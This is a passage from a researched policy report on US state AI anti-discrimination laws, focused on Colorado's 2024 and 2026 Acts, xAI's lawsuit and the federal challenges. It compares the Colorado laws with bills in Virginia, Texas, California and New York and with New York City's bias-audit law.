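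The order could still put pressure on a state through lawsuits and money. Colorado's legislators knew about it. *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, a Colorado General Assembly staff note, says that the order singles out the 2024 Act. The note also mentions a January 2026 webinar that helped state legislators understand the order.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Denver. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI asked the court to declare the 2024 Act unconstitutional and stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company.

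xAI has no offices in Colorado, and its main product, Grok, is a general-purpose chatbot. But it has customers in the state, and it argued that Grok counted as high-risk because businesses can use it to screen résumés or speed up mortgage underwriting. It made six claims, two of them about free speech.

In one of its speech claims, xAI challenged the duty of care by arguing that training a model is a series of editorial choices. For example, it said, a developer who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could retrain a model to name Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. xAI argued that if Colorado makes a company retrain its model to reduce disparities, the state is changing what the company says. It also argued that the law favored one viewpoint by making an exception for efforts to increase diversity.

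This argument is stronger for Grok's conversations than for the uses that Colorado regulated, such as decisions about jobs and loans. A rejection letter also consists of words, but employers can't use the First Amendment to escape laws against job discrimination. xAI described the Act as targeting "raw statistical imbalances", although the Act's definition covered only unlawful ones.

The other speech claim concerned the 2024 Act's disclosure requirements, which would have made xAI describe how it tested for discrimination and what it did to reduce it. When a state compels speech, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. The main exception comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that lets states require advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information.

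xAI argued that the exception did not apply because these disclosures were not advertising and because describing "algorithmic discrimination" means taking a side in a live debate. It suggested that Colorado could test models itself and publish the results. That might work for a public chatbot, but the state can't easily test a hiring tool that an employer has configured with its own data.

A California case suggests that courts may not accept the broad version of this claim. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to block the state's law on disclosing training data while xAI's challenge proceeded, and xAI appealed. Courts may treat Colorado's law differently, though, because a list of data sources is more plainly factual than an account of how a company fights discrimination.

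xAI made two more claims based on the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. The first was that the 2024 Act directly regulated transactions in other states, because it protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state that uses Grok to help make a medical decision. It relied on the narrower rule against direct regulation because the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects elsewhere. The second claim was that the burden on national commerce far exceeded any local benefit, and xAI noted that Colorado's legislature had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating. The clinic example shows careless drafting, though a court could deal with it without striking down the rules for decisions made in Colorado.

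xAI's fifth claim was that the Act was too vague. It objected to "reasonable care", despite that standard's long use in negligence cases. It had a better point about "historical discrimination", which the Act left undefined. The company asked how far back one must go, and whether the term includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.

The last claim was that the diversity exception violated the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how governments may classify people by race and sex. xAI argued that a company could escape the duty of care by rebalancing its model by race. But the exception covered only widening a pool of candidates, not choosing among them.

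In its complaint, xAI also quotes Colorado's leaders. Polis wrote in his signing letter that discrimination law ordinarily focuses on intentional conduct, whereas the Act regulated results "regardless of intent". Weiser, the defendant, said in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic".

### The Justice Department's two arguments

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection case once the attorney general certifies its public importance. Weiser did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it the same day. National Law Review describes this as the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order.

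The department made only equal protection arguments, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It did not claim that federal law preempted the Act or that the Act burdened interstate commerce, although Trump's order had named both grounds.

One argument was that the Act compelled discrimination. A deployer had to monitor its system's results, which would inevitably show some disparities between groups. Because the company could be liable for those disparities, it would adjust the system until the groups' results were equal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

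The department's other argument was about the diversity exception. The Justice Department (2026) said in its announcement that the state required companies to prevent unintentional disparities but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The argument about compelled discrimination is based on a real incentive, since a nervous employer might find it easier to adjust scores by group than to prove that a disparity is lawful. But the Act did not require equal results, and a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for instance by dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job. The argument would also apply far beyond AI, because Title VII already makes employers liable for some unintentional disparities. The exception was easier to challenge because Colorado had written a preference for diversity into the text. Legislators could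 have removed the exception without changing the duty of care.

Colorado has not answered any of this in court. Weiser's reply to the complaint was due on 12 June, but the parties agreed to pause the case long before then.

### A pause that also covers the new law

In a *Minute Order* (2026) entered on 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted the parties' joint request for a pause. He gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not rule on whether the Act was constitutional.

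Under the order, Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement for violations of the 2024 Act, or of "any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same session. This covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. xAI must file that request, and any amended complaint, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the passage of a replacement law could also start the 28-day period, but the order mentions only the rules.

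The 2026 Act is a replacement from that session, so although its duties begin on 1 January 2027, the only official who can enforce them has agreed not to. For example, if Colorado adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 12 April, the protected period would end on 26 April. On a literal reading, the attorney general could never pursue an employer for explanations it failed to send before 26 April, even if the state won.

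The text of the restriction also isn't limited to xAI, so other companies could argue that it protects them too. Crenshaw asked Colorado in October for a grace period from enforcement, and the order already seems to provide one of uncertain length.

Judge Chung wrote that the pause would not harm people outside the case. That conclusion was reasonable in April, when no duties had taken effect. It will be harder to defend from January, because a rejected tenant who receives no explanation can't sue over it herself, and the state will not be able to act for her.

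By 16 November, the docket listed no request for an injunction and no amended complaint. Its latest entries, from 2 October, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. With the 2024 Act repealed, a court would probably dismiss the original claims as moot. xAI may decide that the new law isn't worth challenging, but if it never files, the event that ends the pause will never occur. In that case, Jena Griswold, who takes over as attorney general and as defendant in January, could ask the court to lift the restriction. She could also ask the court to limit the restriction to xAI sooner than that.

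### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC missed its March deadline. In the summer of 2026 it voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement, and it took comments until 31 July.

Under this theory, a company that sells an AI system tells customers, openly or by implication, that the system is accurate and suited to its task. If the company secretly distorts the outputs for ideological reasons, customers don't get what they reasonably expected, and the company has deceived them in violation of federal law. A state law that requires the company to distort its outputs would therefore force it to break federal law. In its announcement, the FTC said Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models, and that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with the federal scheme.

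Under this theory, a vendor that adjusted its tenant-screening tool to comply with the 2024 Act could have deceived the landlords who bought it.

The theory is right that a state can't require what federal law forbids, but it depends on the vendor keeping the adjustment secret. The vendor could have avoided deceiving anyone by telling landlords about the adjustment. The 2024 Act's disclosure rules already required that, so a company could apparently have obeyed both laws.

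The theory also assumes that adjusting a model's output makes it less accurate. If a tenant-screening model learned from biased evictions, its scores partly measure the landlords' behavior. Correcting for that could predict more accurately who will pay the rent.

A policy statement also has limited legal force. It explains to companies how the FTC interprets its statute, but a court would still have to decide for itself whether a conflict exists.

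Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC was criticizing by the time the comment period closed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Judging by the title of Arnold & Porter's analysis, the FTC considered the narrower replacement "not enough". Yet the FTC's theory fits the 2026 Act poorly, because an employer that tells an applicant that a program ranked her, and corrects a false criminal record in her file, hasn't altered a truthful output. Human review comes closest to doing so, since a person may overrule the score, but the score itself doesn't change.

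### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order can't do. In 2025 the Senate rejected an early attempt, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House again asked for a national standard in a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

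That wording might spare much of Colorado's law. The employer's duty to explain a rejection, for example, concerns how it uses a finished product. But the developer of a hiring tool must give employers documentation about it, and a court could treat that duty as a rule about development. A bill limited to development could therefore leave applicants' rights in place while removing the documents that employers need to honor them.

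A later Senate draft looked broader. In September, Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Colorado had just abandoned its own duty of care, though the one in the Senate proposal apparently had a different purpose.

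Trump's order also bars the White House from asking Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state government's own use of AI. Colorado's duties toward people who apply for public benefits might therefore remain in force even if Congress preempted its duties for landlords and employers.

By September, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None had ended the patchwork of state AI laws by early December, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to continue after the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

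### Which arguments survive the repeal

Removing the duty of care took away the main target of the federal campaign, but not every argument depended on it:

| Argument | Target in the 2024 Act | What remains to attack in the 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The state forces companies to change a model's outputs | Duty of care | Almost nothing |
| The state compels companies to speak | Reports and statements about discrimination | Notices, explanations and vendors' documentation |
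| The state regulates other states' commerce | Coverage of Colorado residents anywhere | Less, where the decision concerns a job or home in Colorado |
| The terms are too vague | "Reasonable care", "historical discrimination" | "Materially influence", "commercially reasonable" |
| The state compels or permits racial preferences | Duty of care and diversity exception | Almost nothing |
| Compliance deceives customers | Duty of care | Very little |

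The compelled-speech argument is the most important one to follow. Most of the new disclosures are plain facts, such as whether an employer used a program and where its data came from. They also resemble the letters that lenders have sent to rejected borrowers for decades. If courts apply the *Zauderer* exception outside advertising, the new disclosure duties should fit it better than the old ones did. If courts accept xAI's narrow reading of the exception, even factual notices would need a stronger justification.

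The attorney general's rules could make the state's position harder to defend. The August notice suggested that vendors might have to describe their bias tests, which would again require them to write about discrimination in terms set by the state. A rule requiring vendors to disclose only whether they ran tests and the numerical results would be easier to defend.

xAI might also struggle to show that the new law affects it. A developer's duties now apply only to tools that it markets, configures, sells or licenses for consequential decisions. xAI told the court in April that business customers already used Grok for such decisions and that it was pursuing more of them in lending, insurance and housing. If it sells Grok for those purposes, it can probably still sue. If customers merely find their own uses for a general chatbot, its case is weaker.

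The 2026 Act divides liability under existing discrimination laws, some of which cover unintentional disparities. The Justice Department could also object to that, but it would be challenging ordinary civil rights law rather than a special rule for AI.

### Did federal pressure cause the March framework?

The lawsuit, the FTC's proposal and the White House's legislative framework can't have caused the March framework, because all three came later, the White House's by three days. Of the actions aimed at Colorado by name, only the executive order came early enough to have done so.

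Trump's executive order arrived eight weeks after Polis's working group first met. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) appeared the next day, so the members almost certainly knew about the order. It attacked the same duty that the group later dropped, and it threatened to cost the state money. The order may well have strengthened the members who wanted to drop that duty, and outsiders cannot rule this out because the group negotiated in private.

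But Colorado's leaders had wanted most of these changes long before the order. They wrote their open letter in June 2024, before Trump returned to office, and Rodriguez's failed 2025 bill would have deleted the duty of care. The working group's hardest dispute, over liability, also began before the order. The order isn't needed to explain the framework's main features, though it may have made agreement easier.

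The May vote is a partial test of whether federal pressure drove the law's content. After the court's pause on 27 April, companies no longer had to fear enforcement on 30 June if the legislature failed to act, so business groups had less reason to accept a compromise. If federal pressure had been driving the content, the bill introduced four days after the pause should have been weaker than the March draft. It was nearly identical, and the final law was somewhat stricter about cure periods and human review.

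## What other states did with comparable bills

In March 2025, fourteen months before Colorado replaced its 2024 Act, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and a Texas legislator removed the high-risk duties from his own bill. Connecticut's bill had already failed once and failed again soon afterward. Colorado gave up the risk-based model later than these states because only Colorado had enacted it.

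California is the main exception. Its privacy regulator requires some companies to assess risks before they automate important decisions about people, although the state legislature has repeatedly failed to pass a bill with a similar requirement.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's. Its legislature passed House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, on 20 February 2025. The votes were close in both chambers, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*.

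Like Colorado's law, the bill targeted algorithmic discrimination and divided duties between developers and deployers. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, would have had to disclose the tool's risks and limits and try to prevent discrimination. According to the IAPP, the employer would have needed to have a risk management plan or follow industry-supported frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the bill had a reputation for being friendlier to business than Colorado's law. The law firm Steptoe says the attorney general would have enforced it from 1 July 2026.

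Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. He argued that it would cost the state jobs and investment, that its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that it would burden startups without large legal departments the most (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). He also noted that Virginia already had laws on discrimination, privacy and libel.

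The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for the veto the day before the bill passed. It wanted legislators to rely on existing laws and adopt risk-based rules only where those laws fell short. It also complained that nobody had properly analyzed how the bill's impact assessments and liability would affect smaller businesses.

Youngkin's complaint about small businesses is reasonable, though he gave no estimate of the cost. The argument that existing law is enough is weaker, because discrimination law doesn't make companies look for disparities, so evidence that it has failed may take a long time to appear.

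Virginia returned to the subject in 2026 with House Bill 797. The law orders a legislative commission to study whether independent organizations could check AI systems against best-practice standards, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. It does much less than the earlier bill, but the threat of a Republican veto doesn't explain why, since Virginia had a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, by then.

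### Texas: from impact assessments to intent

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the first Texas bill, House Bill 1709, in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it would have outlawed some uses of AI, as the EU does and Colorado never did, and put heavy duties on the developers and deployers of any high-risk system. The bill used Colorado's test for high-risk systems, which was whether the system was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips compared the bill's approach to European regulation.

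House Bill 1709 died in committee. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, House Bill 149, which removed many of the requirements on private companies, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Texas's new law makes it illegal to develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact alone can't prove that intent, and employers no longer have to write impact assessments, as K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) explains.

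In the earlier example, a hiring tool recommended 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. Those numbers alone would not show a violation of Texas's AI law, because the state would also need evidence that someone meant to discriminate. The law therefore does little about unintended bias, though Title VII would still apply to the employer.

The Texas law requires a company to give the attorney general, on request, high-level information about a system's training data, its performance metrics and how the company monitors it after release, according to Davis Polk. The law doesn't require the company to review these matters itself before launch. It also creates a 36-month "sandbox", a program in which developers can test AI with some legal protection.

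Capriglione explained his change of course to IAPP by saying that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, while Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. A campaign group's guide, *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, attributes the change to politics, arguing that technology companies gained confidence after President Trump took office in January 2025 and that Capriglione's fellow Republicans turned against the bill in February.

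The timing fits the second account. Pluribus News reported that Capriglione had still been defending his original bill against critics who warned of an AI arms race with China. But the White House had not yet taken any formal action that would explain the new intent standard. The standard was already in the March bill, a month before Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and nine months before his order on state AI laws.

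### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the state's rules on automated decision-making technology under California's privacy act. The rules bind only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's 2026 Act sets no minimum size for businesses and also covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan points out.

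The rules apply when a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who rejects everyone the tool scores below 50 doesn't count as involved, even if she sends the rejections herself.

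A large employer can therefore avoid the California rules by having a qualified person review each application before a decision is made. Colorado's law provides for human review after the decision, and only for rejected applicants who ask for it. California's approach could lead to people reviewing more applications, but its rules would not then require the employer to tell applicants that a tool had scored them. Colorado's law would require a notice if the score materially influenced the result.

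#### Risk assessments

The same California regulations require a business to write a risk assessment before using covered technology for a significant decision. The business must describe its purpose and safeguards, the personal data involved, the system's logic and output, the benefits, and the possible harm to consumers. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. If the use began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. By April 2028, companies must send the agency summary information about their first assessments, and an executive must attest to it.

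This is a duty to look for problems in advance, the kind Colorado removed from its AI law, but it is lighter than what the 2024 Act required. The assessment covers privacy in general, and unlawful discrimination is one of several harms a business may consider. Businesses have no duty of reasonable care and don't have to review the system each year to establish that it isn't discriminating. A business that keeps a qualified human involved doesn't need an assessment for the tool unless something else triggers one, such as the processing of sensitive data.

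Because Colorado's privacy act still requires an assessment for some profiling, the two states differ most in employment, which that act generally leaves out.

#### Opt-out or appeal

California businesses must let people opt out of the automated process before a significant decision, or let them appeal the decision afterward to a person who can overturn it. A tenant who opts out of a landlord's screening software would go through an alternative process, which the landlord must describe in its notice.

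In hiring and school admissions, a business doesn't have to offer either choice if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer with the 60-to-36 result would have trouble relying confidently on this exception. The rule thus gives employers a reason to compare results for men and women, though they don't have to publish the comparison or show it to anyone before claiming the exception.

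The two sets of rules, both of which start on 1 January 2027, compare as follows:

| | California's rules | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | Businesses above a size or data threshold | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Role of the tool | Decides without qualified human involvement | Materially influences the decision |
| Fields | Finance, housing, education, employment, health care | The same, plus insurance and government services |
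| Price and other terms | Only the provision or denial of a service | Covered if they are likely to limit access |
| Risk assessment before use | Yes | No |
| Notice before use | How the tool works, the human's role, the right to opt out | That the organization uses the technology, and how to learn more |
| Information afterward | The output and how the business used it, on request | The decision and the tool's role, automatically after an adverse outcome |
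| Human alternative | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Review if commercially reasonable |

For the people it covers, California's version is stronger on nearly every line. It covers far fewer decisions.

### What happened to California's AB 1018

These assessments survived, but California's legislators don't necessarily support the risk-based model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, tried for several years to pass a law on automated decisions. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required developers and deployers in every industry to write an impact assessment before first using a tool and every year afterward. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, counted the bill's defeat among the year's wins for business.

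Her next bill, AB 1018, required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and deployers to submit them to outside audits. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), the Service Employees International Union's California branch and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill, and the Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June 2025. EPIC (2025) supported it and likened it to the Colorado AI Act.

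In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018 until 2026. LAist reported that she wanted more time to talk with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to technology companies' concerns.

Amendments in August 2026 removed the bill's impact assessments and audits. The new text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), is close to the law Polis had signed three months earlier. It defines an "adverse outcome" in much the same words, including the test for prices and other terms. It also requires the same general notice before a decision and sets the same 30-day deadline for a description afterward. Like Colorado's law, it makes allowances for organizations under the federal health privacy law and for FDA-regulated medical devices.

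The overlap is too specific to be a coincidence, so California's drafters had probably seen Colorado's framework or a text based on it. A rejected applicant in California, however, could have asked which "key parameters" disproportionately affected the result, which is closer to a reason for the decision than anything in Colorado's statute.

Dropping the assessments did not satisfy the bill's opponents. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) calls the amendments meaningful improvements, but the Orange County business group still opposed the bill because it would create new compliance duties and liability for businesses in one state. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) lists the last action on 30 August, when the Senate moved the bill to its final reading. The session ended the next day with no recorded vote, so the bill apparently died.

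The August version's failure suggests that impact assessments, the usual explanation for why these bills fail, were not the only obstacle. Connecticut's House likewise never voted on the narrowed 2025 bill.

California's risk assessment rules survived because an agency wrote them under an existing privacy law, so they didn't need a new vote in the legislature.

### How the 2026 bills fared

Legislators have not lost interest in AI. MultiState was tracking 902 AI bills in 48 states in March 2025, and Engine counts more than 1,500 in 45 states for the 2026 sessions. Only a small share would have regulated decisions about individuals, and eight of the more prominent ones turned out like this:

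| Bill | Assessment or testing by private companies | Latest recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Law |
| Connecticut SB 5 | None | Law |
| California SB 947, on firing and discipline | None, but a human must confirm some results | Law |
| California SB 503, on clinical tools | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias | Law |
| California AB 1018 | Removed in August | No final Senate vote |
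| New York S 1169 | Independent audits | Passed the Senate, sent to the Assembly in June |
| New York A 768 / S 1962 | Risk programs and regular impact assessments | Introduced, as of March |
| New York A 773 / S 8115, on lending | Yearly impact assessment, with a published summary | Awaiting further votes in both chambers in May |

Three of the eight comparable bills, all in New York, would have required impact assessments or audits. None of the three had become law, while four of the other five had. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so any of the three that haven't passed by then must start again in January 2027.

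New York's Senate nevertheless passed a risk-based bill. S 1169, the New York AI Act, targets algorithmic discrimination and would require independent audits of high-risk systems. It would go further than Colorado's repealed 2024 Act, which let deployers review their own systems. The Steptoe (2026) tracker describes A 768 and S 1962 as requiring risk policies and impact assessments from developers and deployers in several industries, much like the 2024 Act. The lending bill covers only banks but would make them publish a summary of their findings, which the 2024 Act did not require.

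California's SB 503 is a different kind of exception. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it requires developers of software that helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment to make reasonable efforts to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks of biased results. This resembles the duty of care in Colorado's 2024 Act but applies to only one type of product. Newsom signed it four months after Polis signed the repeal. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents it as one of several protections for patients.

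SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, also covers a single use. A California employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee can ask which of her data the employer used. Tobey and colleagues write that no other state has such a ban.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this time labor leaders told him a package of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them. CalChamber still opposed SB 947 because it considered the definitions overly broad, much as business groups had objected to Colorado's law. Unions had also sponsored AB 1018, so their support wasn't enough by itself. A bill about firing employees has fewer opponents than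 one that also covers landlords, banks and hospitals.

Health insurance bills followed the same pattern. Colorado adopted House Bill 1139 in the same session it dropped its duty of care. The law bars health insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups, and it requires a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that AI recommends. Washington passed a bill on the same subject.

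### Frontier models and chatbots

Many legislators turned to regulating chatbots and the companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires safety protocols meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied against it. New York amended its RAISE Act to match the California law closely. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. Chatbots drew even more bills, close to 100 in 34 states by Engine's count, and at least a dozen became law. Oregon's chatbot law lets individuals sue. California's SB 1119 requires companion chatbot companies to write a risk assessment for child users and submit to independent child safety audits.

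Some risk-based duties have moved to model makers, along with the assessment and audit methods that Colorado gave up, but the new duties address different harms. Frontier laws address the risk that a model could help cause a disaster, and companion chatbot laws address the risk that a product could hurt a child who talks to it. Neither kind of law addresses whether a landlord's scoring program rejects too many Black tenants. That program may be a simple statistical model from a small vendor, which a frontier law wouldn't cover.

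Outside review could eventually connect these subjects. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a law on independent verification of AI. The firm expects audits to become more important for companies that use AI. That may be right, but the laws require little so far. Virginia's law orders a study, and the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026) describes California's system of third-party review as voluntary.

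### An end to comprehensive laws, or a narrower common model?

Engine calls the retreat from Colorado's original model the biggest story of the 2026 legislative sessions. IAPP found that even broad laws with lighter duties, like the one in Texas, had become less common as states wrote separate bills for health care, mental health and employment. On this view, states will stop passing comprehensive AI laws, and companies will face many narrow ones instead. Engine doesn't consider this a win for startups, because a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations.

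Others expect large states to set a shared standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on frontier models and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few states write rules that the whole market follows. This has largely happened for frontier models, since California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

The evidence for a common model is weaker for decisions about jobs, homes and loans. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules both require a notice before a covered decision and information afterward, and both usually give people some way to involve a human. A company that operates in both states could build one process around the stricter requirement on each point. AB 1018 would have brought California's statutes closer to Colorado's. But California's legislature did not pass the bill that copied Colorado's wording. Connecticut enacted only the notice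 requirement, and only for employment, while Texas enacted none of these rights for private-sector decisions.

The Republican governor of Virginia and the Democratic governors of Connecticut and Colorado all worried about the cost to their states' AI industries. The bills in Virginia and Texas failed before Trump's executive order threatened states with lawsuits. New York's Senate has already approved a bill that is stricter than the law Colorado abandoned.

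## What is known about whether audits, notices and human review work

Neither of Colorado's AI laws has yet applied to a real decision, so evidence on whether their duties work must come from elsewhere. New York City has required bias audits and notices for some hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers have also tested whether people correct biased software, both in experiments and in real institutions. They know much less about how often people use a right to an explanation or an appeal.

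### New York City's bias audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless they arrange a bias audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

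The auditor mostly compares selection rates, as in the earlier hiring example, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must report each group's "impact ratio", which is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. For example, if 120 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women score above the median, the rates are 60 and 40 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67.

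An impact ratio of 0.67 is below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies use, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, in which case the ratio may be a poor guide to any one employer's applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

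New York City's AI hiring law has a narrow scope. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, even though a competitor using the same software might.

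### The search for audits at 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices on employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report the results:

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
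| All | 391 | 18 (5 percent) | 13 (3 percent) |

The study can't show whether the 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. Some might not use such a tool, or might not rely on it enough for the law to apply. Some might also send their notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or lawfully posting nothing. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

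The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Those clients had a financial reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff in a federal discrimination case, which could cost much more. The public audits therefore can't show how biased the tools in use are, or whether the tools are improving.

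One employer told the researchers that it complied with the law by not using such tools in hiring for New York City jobs, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the employer's recruiters were without the software, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, gives the figure as nine of twelve calls and reports only two real complaints in two years.

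The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their consulting firm sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.) The comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

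The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But most test callers failed to get through, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

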